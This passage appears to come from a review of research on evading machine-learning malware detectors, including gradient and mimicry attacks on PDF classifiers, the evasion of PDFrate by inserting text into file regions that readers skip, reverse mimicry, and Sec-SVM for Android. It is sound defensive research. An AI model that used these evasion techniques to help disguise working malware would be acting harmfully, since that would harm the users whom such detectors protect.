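The LK attacker did only slightly worse than the PK attacker. The paper plots the results but gives no single figure for the gap. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a later survey by three members of the research group, reports that the LK attack evaded most of the classifiers after adding 30 to 40 keywords, and all of them with enough changes.

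The linear case suggests one reason the loss was so small. To attack a linear SVM, the attacker only needs to know which few keywords count most strongly towards "benign", not their accurate weights, and 100 files may well be enough to find those keywords.

Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another, at least when both use the same learning algorithm. Fogla and colleagues had already developed attacks on a substitute profile of network traffic in 2006, but they had not measured how much less effective these were than attacks made with the real profile. Research on why attacks transfer came several years later.

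### How far the small gap generalises

The finding that limited knowledge barely weakens an attacker comes from experiments whose conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers drew the surrogate data from the test set, which came from the same two sources as the training data. A real attacker would have to collect PDFs elsewhere, without knowing which malicious and benign files the detector's developer had used. The files under attack also came from the test set, so a surrogate may have been trained on some of the files that the attacker then modified. The limited-knowledge attacker also knew all the features exactly and used the same type of classifier as the target.

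The PDF study used only 1,000 files, a small data set even for its time. Its keyword features came from a detector whose developers had used 11,157 malicious and 9,989 benign files, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, and Šrndić and Laskov's detector used more than 650,000 files in all. Each half of the PDF study's data held about 250 benign files, and 0.5% of 250 is roughly one file, so the threshold depended on how one or two benign PDFs scored. Averaging over five splits reduces this problem but does not remove it, because every split reuses the same files.

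The study also tested only one set of features, which was convenient for the attacker. Adding a comment to a PDF raises the count of /Comment, and adding a page can raise the count of /PageLayout. The study argued that such additions are easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. But its experiments changed only the feature values and didn't build the modified PDFs. Šrndić and Laskov did build modified PDFs in 2014, in tests against the detector PDFrate.

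Other systems show much larger gaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), an attack that changed 10 bytes succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker had the target model, but only 35% of the time when the attacker had a single substitute trained with a different random seed. The attacker with the substitute arguably knew more than the LK attacker of 2013, yet its success rate fell far more. Training several substitutes raised the success rate towards that of the direct attack, so part of the loss came from relying on only one. The 2013 experiment shows that an attacker can succeed with limited knowledge, but its small gap is not a reliable estimate for other detectors.

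### When the mimicry term helped

The researchers repeated the PDF attacks with λ = 500. They chose this value so that the term would be roughly as strong as the classifier's own score. For speed, they used only the 50 nearest benign files to estimate the density. The effect depended on the type of classifier:

| Target | PK attack without the term | Effect of the term under PK | Effect of the term under LK |
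|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always succeeds with 5 to 10 added keywords | Less success | Less success |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Succeeds less often than against the linear SVM | Clearly more success | No significant improvement |
| Neural network | Stalls early on most files | More success | More success |

The linear SVM's score falls steadily in one direction, so the attack without the mimicry term already took the most direct route. Adding the term could only turn the attack away from that direction, which used up part of the modification budget.

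The neural networks, which had a single hidden layer, at first looked much more secure than either SVM. The plain attack had trouble with them because their gradient can be close to zero. The network's output g(x) lies between 0 and 1, and every component of the gradient contains the factor g(x)(1 − g(x)). If the network gives a malicious file an output of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, so the surface around the file is almost flat and the search stops after a few steps. The mimicry term still has a slope there because it depends on the distance to benign files, not on the network's output. Adding this term let the search cross the flat region and reach a point where the score began to fall.

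The RBF kernel can produce a similar problem. Each stored training example's influence on the score fades exponentially with the squared distance, so the score hardly changes at points far from all the examples. A plain search can also settle in a local minimum, where every small step raises the score although the classifier still detects the file. Under perfect knowledge, the term led the search out of such places. The 2014 chapter found no significant benefit under limited knowledge and did not explain the difference. The attacker could only add keywords, which may have affected the nonlinear results generally, since a malicious file that already contains too many of some keyword cannot be made to resemble a benign file with fewer.

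The neural networks' apparent security was therefore largely a failure of the attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) later catalogued ways in which gradient attacks fail even though the classifier isn't robust, including getting stuck in a flat region. They propose running the attack again with no limit on the changes. An attacker with no such limit could turn any input into a benign one, so if the attack still fails, the search is at fault. This check would need care in the PDF study, because the attacker could not remove keywords and so might be unable to match any benign file. Pintor and colleagues also recommend changing the function that the attack minimises, as the mimicry term had done in 2013.

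A perfect-knowledge test shows the worst case only if the attack algorithm makes good use of that knowledge. Biggio and Roli say that such tests give an empirical upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, but the same PK attacker, with the same budget and neural network, did more damage with the mimicry term than without it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* points out that even an attacker who has the trained model may do better by searching on a surrogate with a smoother score and then trying the result on the target.

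The 2013 experiments always combined the mimicry term with a classifier's score, either the target's or a surrogate's. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the term could guide attacks on classifiers with no usable gradient, such as decision trees, but left this to future work. They did not test an attacker who had only benign files to copy, so their results show only what mimicry can add to an attack that already uses a score.

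Biggio and colleagues also concluded that a classifier that encloses the benign samples tightly, and treats the empty regions around them as suspicious, forces the attacker to imitate benign files closely. That may be impossible for a file that has to carry a working exploit. Designers could penalise a classifier during training for accepting inputs from low-density regions, or add simulated attacks to the training data. They expected either change to raise the false positive rate, because some unusual files are harmless.

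## Tests against a deployed PDF malware detector, 2014 to 2019

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov built working malicious PDFs, not just feature vectors, and submitted them to PDFrate, a detector available through a public website. They repeated their attacks, varying what the attacker knew, to see how much each kind of knowledge helped.

### What outsiders knew about PDFrate

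Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University published PDFrate in 2012. Its classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training files. Each tree votes on a submitted PDF, and the score is the percentage that vote "malicious". PDFrate's website showed users this score, which gives an attacker more information than a verdict alone.

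PDFrate computes 202 features, such as the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the position of certain keywords. Its developers had described 135 of them and published the learning algorithm, its settings and a list of the 10,000 files in one of their training sets. These files came from the public Contagio collection, and half were malicious. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the version trained on those files. They acknowledged that PDFrate was a convenient target, since nobody retrained it regularly and better-known detectors use features that are secret or harder to control.

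For speed, PDFrate searches a PDF's raw bytes for text patterns instead of parsing the file properly. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a trailer points to a table of the objects' locations, and skips anything between the table and the trailer. PDFrate reads that gap, so inserting the text "obj obj" there raises its object count by two without changing what a PDF reader does. Inserting a second author field makes PDFrate ignore the first, so some values can go down as well as up. By inserting text this way, the researchers could set 35 features freely and increase another 33.

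The researchers could rarely give every feature its exact intended value, because many features depend on one another. In one file, the attack called for an author field that had a length of zero but also contained eleven characters, and the field in the finished file had eleven. Making a file longer also shifts the relative position of every keyword in it. The researchers therefore measured success on the finished files. They also submitted each file to Wepawet, an online analysis service, which confirmed that the exploits still worked.

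### Four attackers

Šrndić and Laskov classify attackers by their knowledge of the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C), meaning the learning algorithm and its settings. Knowledge of each is either high or low, which gives eight scenarios. "High" means enough to give the attacker a substantial advantage, so an attacker who can read 135 of 202 features counts as knowing F. They tested only the four scenarios with high knowledge of F, because they knew of no technique for attackers without it.

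| Scenario | Attacker's data | Attacker's local classifier | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Surrogate data | SVM | Mimicry, gradient |
| FC | Surrogate data | Random forest | Mimicry |
| FT | PDFrate's training files | SVM | Mimicry, gradient |
| FTC | PDFrate's training files | Random forest | Mimicry |

The FC attacker closely matches the limited-knowledge attacker of 2013. The F attacker knows less, because it must guess the classifier type. The FTC attacker has nearly perfect knowledge. It can rerun PDFrate's training, but it lacks 67 of the features and will not get exactly the same trees.

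The researchers collected the surrogate data separately from the training data, unlike in 2013. They took malicious files from uploads to VirusTotal in March 2012 and benign files from Google searches. The surrogate set was the same size as PDFrate's training set.

Every attack started from the same 100 malicious files, drawn at random from PDFrate's training set. PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. These files should have been harder to disguise than new malware because the classifier had been trained on them. The attackers did all their preparation offline and sent PDFrate only the finished files.

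### Mimicry with a local judge

The mimicry attack follows a simple procedure:

1. Pick a benign PDF at random and copy its values for the modifiable features into the malicious file's feature vector, as far as the file allows.
2. Build a PDF that comes as close as possible to the new vector.
3. Repeat with other benign PDFs until there are 30 candidates.
4. Score the candidates with a local classifier and submit only the one with the lowest score.

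The attacker's knowledge affects both the choice of benign files to copy and how well a local classifier can evaluate the 30 candidates. An attacker with the training data can copy files that PDFrate has learned to classify as benign, while other attackers depend on their own benign files being similar to the training data. The local classifier predicts PDFrate's scores better if it is the same type of classifier and is trained on the same data. Using it makes the attack a partial surrogate attack, because it substitutes for PDFrate's decision function, which a pure mimicry attacker would not use at all.

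The gradient attack was the 2013 method with the mimicry term. It cannot run on a random forest like PDFrate's, because the score changes in jumps, so the researchers ran it on an SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate.

Neither attack limited the number of changes, only which features the attacker could alter and in which direction. One malicious file grew from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes, and PDFrate counted 29 more pages and 86 more fonts in it. The gradient attack altered about 45 features in nearly every file, so its success did not depend on a few important features, unlike its success against the linear SVM in 2013.

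### How much the extra knowledge helped

All four attackers succeeded. Mimicry lowered the median score from about 100% to 42% in scenario F, 37% in FC and 28% in FTC. The gradient attack lowered it to 34% in F and 29% in FT. In every case except mimicry in scenario F, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%.

Going from the least to the most knowledge therefore improved mimicry by about 14 percentage points. About 5 of those came from using the right type of classifier as the judge, and the other 9 came from adding the training data. The training data improved both the judge and the benign files to copy, so the experiment cannot separate those two effects.

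The local random forest clearly predicted PDFrate's scores better when trained on PDFrate's real training data. With surrogate data, it gave the chosen files a median score of about 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. Selection probably made the first error larger, because choosing the lowest of 30 scores favours candidates that the local forest happens to underrate, and a forest trained on the wrong data underrates more of them. The attacker will then often reject a candidate that PDFrate would have scored lower. This helps explain why a less-informed mimicry attacker does worse even though copying a benign file requires no knowledge of the classifier.

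Šrndić and Laskov found it curious that the improvement was not larger. The surrogate SVM in scenario F was a poor model of the target. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its own kind of data but only 61% on PDFrate's training files, where guessing would get about 50%. It also rated more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before the attack changed them. Yet the gradient attack on this SVM came within 6 points of the best result in the study. The researchers did give the F attacker a little help that a real one would lack, by scaling the SVM's features using averages from PDFrate's training data.

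The gap is probably small partly because benign PDFs differ from malicious ones in similar ways, whatever their source. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* notes that malicious PDFs typically have fewer pages and much less content. An attacker can then use almost any ordinary document as a template.

The 67 undisclosed features also gave little protection. Smutz and Stavrou, who had access to PDFrate's source code, found in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (2015) that none of these features ranked among the 20 most important. PDFrate's accuracy also stopped improving beyond about 130 features, so the hidden ones may have mostly duplicated information in the public ones.

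Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features matters most to an attacker, followed by knowledge of the training data. Their experiments support the claim about training data better than the claim about features, because they never simulated an attacker who didn't know the features.

### The gap depends on the threshold

A median score does not show how many files get through, and PDFrate's developers had not set a threshold for calling a file malicious. Smutz and Stavrou (2017), in *When a Tree Falls*, a paper first presented in 2016, regenerated the attack files with the published code and submitted them to PDFrate again. Their results closely matched the originals. They also counted how many of the 100 files fell into each range of scores, which allows a comparison at two thresholds:

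| Attack | Files scoring below 50% | Files scoring 25% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, F | 72 | 2 |
| Mimicry, FC | 85 | 7 |
| Mimicry, FT | 74 | 10 |
| Mimicry, FTC | 95 | 33 |
| Gradient, F | 99 | 7 |
| Gradient, FT | 99 | 4 |

If PDFrate blocked every file scoring 50% or more, the F attacker's mimicry would succeed about three quarters as often as the FTC attacker's. If it blocked every file scoring above 25%, the FTC attacker would succeed 33 times and the F attacker twice with the same files. The FTC attacker's extra knowledge lowered most scores modestly, but enough to bring many more files below the stricter threshold.

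The results also depended on the attack method. At the 50% threshold, the gradient attack with the least knowledge got 99 files through, more than mimicry with the most knowledge. At the 25% threshold, the same gradient attack got 7 files through, while mimicry got 33. The FTC result is therefore not a worst case for PDFrate, and an attack designed for random forests might have done better.

The starting score of about 100% also overstates how well PDFrate detected malware before the attack, because the 100 files came from its training set. In their 2015 report, Smutz and Stavrou tested the same classifier on PDFs that users had uploaded to VirusTotal between November 2013 and October 2014. It missed 34.8% of the malicious ones at the 50% threshold, although they saw no sign that the files were designed to evade it. A newer version, trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university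 network, missed 3.57%.

### A defence that expected a different attack

PDFrate's developers had considered evasion from the start. In their 2012 paper, they described an attacker who knows the average and spread of the six most important features among benign training files, and who replaces a malicious file's values for those features with random values drawn from the benign range. As a defence, they altered some of the malicious training samples in the same way and kept the "malicious" label, so that the classifier would learn to recognise such files. Šrndić and Laskov call this defence vaccination.

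A reproduction of the attack with ten features greatly reduced accuracy when applied directly to feature vectors, but it was largely ineffective when used to build real PDFs. Only five of the ten features could be modified, and changing one also altered others.

Vaccination worked well against the attack the defender anticipated, but the vaccinated classifier's detection accuracy fell below 10% on files from the researchers' own FTC mimicry attack. Vaccinating the classifier with samples of that attack restored its resistance. The researchers concluded that the defence works when the defender predicts the attack correctly, which they considered unrealistic.

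### Reverse mimicry

In 2013, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto reversed the mimicry attack in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*. Their reverse mimicry attack starts with a benign PDF and inserts a malicious payload, changing the file's structure as little as possible. Its three versions insert an executable program, a complete malicious PDF and malicious JavaScript, respectively.

This attacker needs no access to the target's training data, parameters or scores, but does need to understand PDFs and benefits from a general idea of how detectors work. For example, hiding a malicious PDF inside a compressed part of another file helps only if the detector does not decompress that part.

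Reverse mimicry often evaded PDFrate better than the best-informed ordinary mimicry (FTC). Maiorca and colleagues originally reported average scores of 7.1% for embedded programs, 0.8% for embedded PDFs and 14.8% for injected JavaScript. Smutz and Stavrou found the submissions in PDFrate's records, where the averages were higher, at 17.0%, 3.0% and 31.6%. They could not determine why. In their later test of 100 files of each type, 200 of the 300 files scored 25% or less, compared with 33 of 100 for FTC mimicry.

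An attacker with almost no knowledge of the classifier thus did better than one who could nearly rebuild it, but the two also had different abilities. The ordinary mimicry attacker had to keep an existing malicious file intact and could alter only 68 features, whereas the reverse mimicry attacker started with a file that already had a normal structure and could hide the payload. These results show that testing one well-informed attacker does not establish a limit on what less-informed attackers can do by other means.

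The embedded PDFs evaded PDFrate because its software never examined them. All of these files contained the same malicious document. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted it and submitted it separately, the two versions of PDFrate scored it 97.6% and 100%. They note that operators usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that extracts embedded files first. The newer version performed much better on the other two types, giving none of those files a score of 25% or less, but 81 of the 100 files with an embedded PDF still scored that low.

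*Digital Investigation of PDF Files* later tested several detectors on 1,500 reverse mimicry files: 500 with embedded programs, 500 with injected JavaScript and 500 with embedded PDFs. Detectors that look at a PDF's structure, including PDFrate, were good at finding embedded programs but struggled with injected JavaScript. Only Slayer NEO was effective against embedded PDFs, because it extracts and analyzes them separately. No detector handled all three types. The paper notes that PDFrate's operators could block the 2014 attacks, which inserted features into parts of a file that Adobe Reader skips, by making PDFrate skip those parts too. This change would not stop an attacker who adds real objects to the PDF.

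### Treating disagreement as a warning

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou proposed a defence that does not require predicting the attack. When a file resembles the training data, most trees in a random forest vote the same way. When it does not, each tree has to extrapolate, and their votes tend to split. If v is the share of trees voting for one class, the agreement is

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

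which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for a tie. If A is below 0.5, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious", the detector reports "uncertain" and the operator examines the file by other means.

Most of the 2014 attack files fell in this range. Even FTC mimicry, which got 95 files below 50%, got only 33 past the new rule, and none of the other attacks got more than 10 past it. Among roughly 100,000 PDFs from a real network, the newer version of PDFrate labelled only 0.46% of the benign files uncertain, compared with 1.6% for the older version, and caught all 273 malicious ones. On the VirusTotal files, half of which were malicious, the older version labelled 18.9% uncertain, so the share of uncertain files depends heavily on how well the training data matches what the detector receives.

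The two versions of PDFrate used the same features and algorithm but different training data, so Smutz and Stavrou could also test how much it helps to keep the training data secret. They took the files that the FTC attacker had prepared for the older version and submitted them to the newer one. The number scoring 25% or less fell from 33 to 7, but 84 files still scored below 50%. Keeping the training data secret therefore did little unless it was combined with the "uncertain" range. They advise operators to keep the training data secret and perhaps to hide the exact scores, since an attacker can use the scores to learn which changes help.

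The method can extend to other classifiers if the defender builds an ensemble of them. A single SVM gave very low scores to the files from the gradient attack. When the researchers replaced it with 100 SVMs, each trained on a random subset of the features, only 3 of the 100 files from scenario F and 8 from FT still passed as benign. Giving each SVM a different sample of the training data did not help.

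In all of these tests, the attack files came from methods designed before the defence existed. Some of the attackers knew PDFrate's features, data and algorithm, but none knew about the "uncertain" range. An attacker who did could try more than 30 benign files, or keep changing a file until the local forest classified it as benign rather than uncertain. Smutz and Stavrou accept that evasion is still possible but argue that it now requires imitating benign files more completely. Their experiments show that the defence catches existing attacks, but don't measure how much harder it makes evasion for attackers who know about it.

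### Stronger mimicry against hardened classifiers

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) asked whether a classifier that has learned to resist one attack also resists others, a problem that vaccination had failed to solve. To harden a classifier, they attacked it, added the evasive samples to its training data, labeled as malware, and retrained it. They repeated this until the attack produced no new samples or they reached a set number of rounds.

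One form of hardening used EvadeML, an attack from Xu, Qi and Evans's *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016). EvadeML randomly inserts, deletes or swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising variants and changes them again. A sandbox, an isolated test system, checks whether each variant is still malicious. The attacker does not know the target's features, training data or algorithm, but sees its score for every variant. Tong and colleagues allowed up to 20 rounds of 48 variants per file.

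The other form of hardening used a feature-space attack with a penalty for large changes. In a refined version, the attack could not change "conserved features", the researchers' term for features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. For one detector, they found 8 such features among about 6,000.

They applied these methods to four SVM classifiers. SL2013, which Šrndić and Laskov had designed, and its successor Hidost look at the paths that connect objects in a PDF. The other two were local copies of PDFrate that used its 135 public features, one with their numerical values and one recording only whether each value was zero. The researchers then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files against every version. The table gives the percentage of files for which the attack failed:

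| Classifier | Original | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space | Feature space with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate copy, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFrate copy, zero or not | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Hardening with EvadeML looked like the best or nearly the best choice for every classifier when the researchers tested only against EvadeML. The ranking changed when they tried other attacks.

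Two of these were versions of the 2014 mimicry attack on the PDFrate copies. In both, the attacker knew all the features the copies used and chose the best of 30 candidates by the target's own scores. The basic version imitated 30 randomly chosen benign files. The stronger version, called Mimicry+, imitated the 30 benign files that the target rated most benign, and submitted only candidates that a sandbox had confirmed were still malicious.

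Basic mimicry was largely ineffective against the classifiers that resisted EvadeML. Mimicry+ evaded the hardened numerical copy of PDFrate most of the time and was somewhat more effective than basic mimicry against the other copy. Since both versions used the same judge, much of the difference probably came from choosing better files to imitate, although the sandbox check may have contributed. In 2014, it had been impossible to separate the effects of the benign files from those of the judge. Mimicry+ uses the target's scores at both stages, so it no longer represents an attacker without access to the decision function.

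Attackers with less information also defeated the classifiers hardened with EvadeML. MalGAN, an attack that requires knowledge of the features but only the verdicts from the target, succeeded every time against most of them. It altered feature vectors rather than actual PDFs, but it only added features, which the researchers considered easy to do in a real file. Reverse mimicry also defeated most of these classifiers. The researchers tested it with 376 of the original 500 files with injected JavaScript, after confirming in a sandbox that those 376 still showed malicious behaviour. They describe the reverse mimicry attacker as having "zero knowledge" of the target classifier. Other papers use that term for an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of a detector protecting it.

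Classifiers hardened in feature space were much harder to evade. With conserved features included, they resisted MalGAN completely, and the hardened copies of PDFrate also withstood Mimicry+. Reverse mimicry still succeeded against some of the structure-based classifiers, partly because it placed JavaScript on paths that they did not use as features. In a final test, the researchers disguised important PDF keywords by writing them in hexadecimal. This always defeated a classifier that used only conserved features, but the classifier hardened in feature space still caught 98% of the files.

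Vaccination had failed because it prepared the classifier for one specific form of evasion. Hardening with EvadeML, a far more powerful attack, had the same weakness. The feature-space attack is less realistic than the other two, but hardening with it probably generalised better because it covers many possible changes, including ones that no existing tool makes.

This robustness came with more false alarms. Tong and colleagues found that feature-space hardening reduced detection at very low false positive rates, although protecting the conserved features limited the loss. Liu and Peng reported a 4.96% false positive rate for their hardened classifier, which would mean almost 5,000 false alarms on a network carrying 100,000 benign PDFs.

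Liu and Peng argue that the underlying problem is that research on PDF malware still relies mainly on the features of PDFrate and Hidost, which attackers can manipulate whatever the training method. Their own detector converts each object in a PDF into something like program code, uses a language model to represent its meaning, and analyzes the graph of references between objects. They report that it resisted every sample from the strongest realistic attacks they tried, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Its accuracy was 99.93% on their main data set and 96.62% on a larger one. They did not repeat the 2014 comparison of F, FC, FT and FTC attackers, so their results do not show how much each kind of knowledge would help against these newer features.

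## Mimicry becomes a knowledge level: the Android malware study of 2017

In the 2013 PDF study, mimicry was an optional term in a gradient attack. In the 2014 study, it meant copying the properties of benign files and using a local classifier to pick the best result. Neither study compared a mimicry attacker with perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers who could make the same number of changes. Demontis and colleagues made that comparison in 2017 on Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which strings an app contains and scores the app with a linear SVM. They treated mimicry as a separate level of knowledge, one step below limited knowledge.

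### Five attackers

Demontis and colleagues write an attacker's knowledge as a vector, θ = (D, X, f), where D is the training data, X the feature set and f the trained classifier. A hat marks a substitute, so D̂ is surrogate data the attacker has collected and f̂ is a surrogate classifier. An empty vector means the attacker uses no knowledge of the detector.

| Attacker | Knowledge | How the attacker changes a malicious app |
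|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | | Makes no changes |
| Obfuscation | | Runs the app through a commercial obfuscation tool |
| Mimicry | (D̂, X) | Makes the app's features resemble those of benign apps |
| Limited knowledge (LK) | (D̂, X, f̂) | Lowers the app's score on a surrogate classifier |
| Perfect knowledge (PK) | (D, X, f) | Lowers the app's score on the target itself |

The zero-effort case is the ordinary held-out test. The obfuscation attacker uses DexGuard, a product that developers of legitimate apps buy to make their code hard to reverse-engineer. This attacker may change a lot of code but doesn't know which changes affect Drebin's output.

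The mimicry and LK attackers both know all of Drebin's features and have the same surrogate data, which includes malicious and benign apps. The only difference is that the LK attacker also knows the learning algorithm, and can therefore train an SVM like the target's. This mimicry attacker knows much more than someone who only has a few benign files to copy.

Demontis and colleagues think it unlikely that a real attacker would obtain Drebin's trained parameters. They include the perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker to find the most damage the other attackers could do.

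### Ranking the features

Drebin's score is w·x + b, so adding or removing a feature shifts the score by that feature's weight, whatever else the app contains. The attacker therefore needs to find the features with the largest weights. All three informed attackers use the procedure that Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already applied to linear spam filters. Each attacker estimates a weight ŵ for every feature, then changes features in decreasing order of |ŵ| until the modification budget runs out.

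The PK attacker uses the true weights, so the procedure finds the lowest score that any attack could reach with the same number of changes and the same rules for changing feature values. The gradient attacks on PDF classifiers gave no such guarantee, because they could stall where the score was flat.

In one version of the experiment, the attackers could only add features. In another, they could also remove features from the code, for example by encrypting a network address and decrypting it when the app runs. They could never remove anything from the manifest, because an app needs the permissions and components it declares there.

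The LK attacker takes ŵ from the surrogate SVM. The mimicry attacker has no classifier and compares frequencies instead:

ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malware) − p(xₖ = 1 | benign)

The two terms are the shares of malicious and benign apps in the surrogate data that have feature k. If 10% of the malicious apps and 45% of the benign ones declare a certain component, its estimated weight is −0.35, and the attacker adds it to malicious apps that lack it. If 60% of the malicious apps and 20% of the benign ones make a certain call, the call's estimated weight is +0.40, and the attacker tries to remove it. Each change brings the malware's feature frequencies closer to those of benign apps. Demontis and colleagues describe this as more sophisticated than the mimicry usually seen in practice, in which an attacker merges a malicious app with a benign one.

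The formula treats each feature separately, whereas an SVM sets all the weights together. If two features nearly always appear in the same apps, the second adds almost no information. An SVM therefore tends to split the weight between them, but the formula counts each one in full. The formula also gives a low rank to any feature that is rare in both classes, even if the SVM gives it a large weight. One of the PK attacker's most frequent changes was to add the USE_CREDENTIALS permission, which only 0.05% of malicious apps had. If 2% of benign apps had it, the mimicry attacker would estimate its weight at about −0.02 and would first try every feature whose frequency differed more between the classes.

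Demontis and colleagues used the same difference in frequencies, measured on the training data, to select Drebin's 10,000 features from more than a million. The mimicry attacker can therefore roughly reconstruct how the designer ranked the features before training, but not what the SVM learned about them. This rough ranking amounts to a very crude surrogate classifier. The gap between the mimicry and limited-knowledge attacks in this study measures how much a trained SVM improves on simple frequency counts.

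### A detector with evenly spread weights

The same reasoning suggests a defence. If a few features have very large weights, an attacker who finds them needs few changes. Demontis and colleagues measure this weakness as the drop in score per changed feature:

Δf(x, x′) = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖

For Drebin, ‖x − x′‖ is the number of features that differ between the original app x and the modified app x′. After K changes, the average drop in score per change cannot exceed the mean of the K largest absolute weights, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the absolute weights of d features add up to 1, the largest lies between 1/d, when all are equal, and 1, when one feature has all the weight. Reducing the largest weight therefore limits what an attacker can gain from any one change.

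The study's hardened detector, Sec-SVM, is trained like a standard SVM, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Whenever a training step pushes a weight past a limit, the algorithm moves it back. Sec-SVM is still a linear classifier, so it can score apps quickly. But it has to rely on many features, some of them redundant, which makes its decisions harder to describe than those of a classifier with only a few important features.

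The researchers chose the limits by testing nine combinations on held-out parts of the training data and maximising

A + 0.01 × S

where A is the detection rate without an attack and S is the average detection rate under PK attacks with increasing budgets. The small factor kept them from giving up much ordinary detection for the sake of robustness. Because they tuned Sec-SVM against a simulated attack, it might seem to risk the failure of PDFrate's vaccination, which worked only against the attack it anticipated. That risk is smaller here. The PK attack is optimal against a linear classifier, so no other method could do better with the same permitted changes.

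### Design of the experiment

In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random from the Drebin collection and divided them equally between the training data and the surrogate data. They tested the classifiers on the remaining apps, nearly 67,000 in each run, and reported the average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

This design is cleaner than the 2013 PDF experiment, which took the surrogate data and the files under attack from the same test set. The 2017 design still favours the LK and mimicry attackers, because they have as much data as the detector's designer, drawn from the same collection, and know exactly which 10,000 features the designer selected.

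Besides standard Drebin and Sec-SVM, the researchers tested an older way of spreading the weights, which averages 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and half of the features. They also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, since an attacker cannot remove those. On unmodified apps, the averaged SVMs did best, with standard Drebin and Sec-SVM slightly behind. The manifest-only version did much worse, so restricting a detector to features that are hard to remove can greatly reduce its detection of unmodified malware.

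### Obfuscation without a target

For the obfuscation test, the researchers applied seven kinds of obfuscation to about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections, producing about 10,500 files. Four kinds each used one DexGuard technique (renaming classes, encrypting strings, replacing direct calls with indirect ones, or encrypting whole classes), and the other three combined these techniques.

Detection stayed at or above 90% for every classifier and every kind of obfuscation. Drebin looks mainly for calls to the Android system, and renaming an app's own classes does not change the names of those calls. The manifest also stayed almost intact. Encrypting whole classes had the greatest effect because it hid many of the calls.

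The figure may somewhat overstate the classifiers' performance, since some of these malicious apps also appear in the Drebin collection, and the classifiers may have trained on unobfuscated copies. The test also does not cover every kind of obfuscation. Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker who packs the entire app and unpacks it only when it runs might defeat Drebin completely. Still, the test shows that extensive changes may achieve little if they do not alter the features the classifiers rely on.

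### Detection under the informed attacks

The PK attacker needed only two changes to reduce standard Drebin's detection rate to 60%, but fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight in each classifier is consistent with this difference. It averaged about 2.5 in standard Drebin, 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the best single change against Sec-SVM had about a fifth of the effect of the best one against Drebin.

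Sec-SVM also changed how attackers had to modify their apps. The PK attacker mostly added features that malware rarely has when evading standard Drebin, but more often removed features common in malware when evading Sec-SVM. One such feature, a call that reads the name of the phone's network operator, appeared in 46% of the malicious apps. Sec-SVM gave nearly all features weights of similar size, with somewhat larger ones for features typical of malware, so adding any one rare benign feature helped the attacker little. Removing a call from working code is usually harder than adding an unused one, so the number of changes alone may understate the extra effort needed to evade Sec-SVM.

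Demontis and colleagues published their results for the limited-knowledge and mimicry attackers only as curves. As they had expected, mimicry was less effective than the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attacks. Sec-SVM's advantage over the other classifiers was clearest against those two stronger attacks.

*Android HIV* (2018) reports a related comparison on Drebin. An attacker with the feature set, the training data and access to the detector's output got 99% of the malicious apps past it, adding an average of 3.5 features to each. An attacker who knew only the feature set got 60% past. The knowledge levels do not exactly match those of the 2017 study, but in both studies an attacker who knew only Drebin's features could often succeed, and further knowledge helped considerably.

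### Why less knowledge costs more changes

An invented example shows how the ranking produces these differences. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.0, and the classifier will label it benign once the score falls below zero. The attacker can add any of four features. The PK attacker knows their true weights, while the other two attackers have only their own estimates:

| Feature | True weight | LK estimate | Mimicry estimate |
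|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.20 |
| D | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The PK attacker adds A, which lowers the score to −0.2 and evades detection with one change. The LK attacker's surrogate classifier overestimates the effect of C, so this attacker adds C and then A. The score falls to 0.5 and then −0.7, so evasion takes two changes. The mimicry attacker adds B, D, C and A, in order of frequency. The score falls to 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and then −1.1, so evasion takes four changes.

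All three attackers know that these four features count towards "benign", so their knowledge affects only the order in which they add them. If the evaluator allows one change, only the PK attacker succeeds. With two or three changes, the LK attacker also succeeds, and with four, all three do. An evaluator could therefore report a large difference between these attackers or none, depending on the number of changes allowed.

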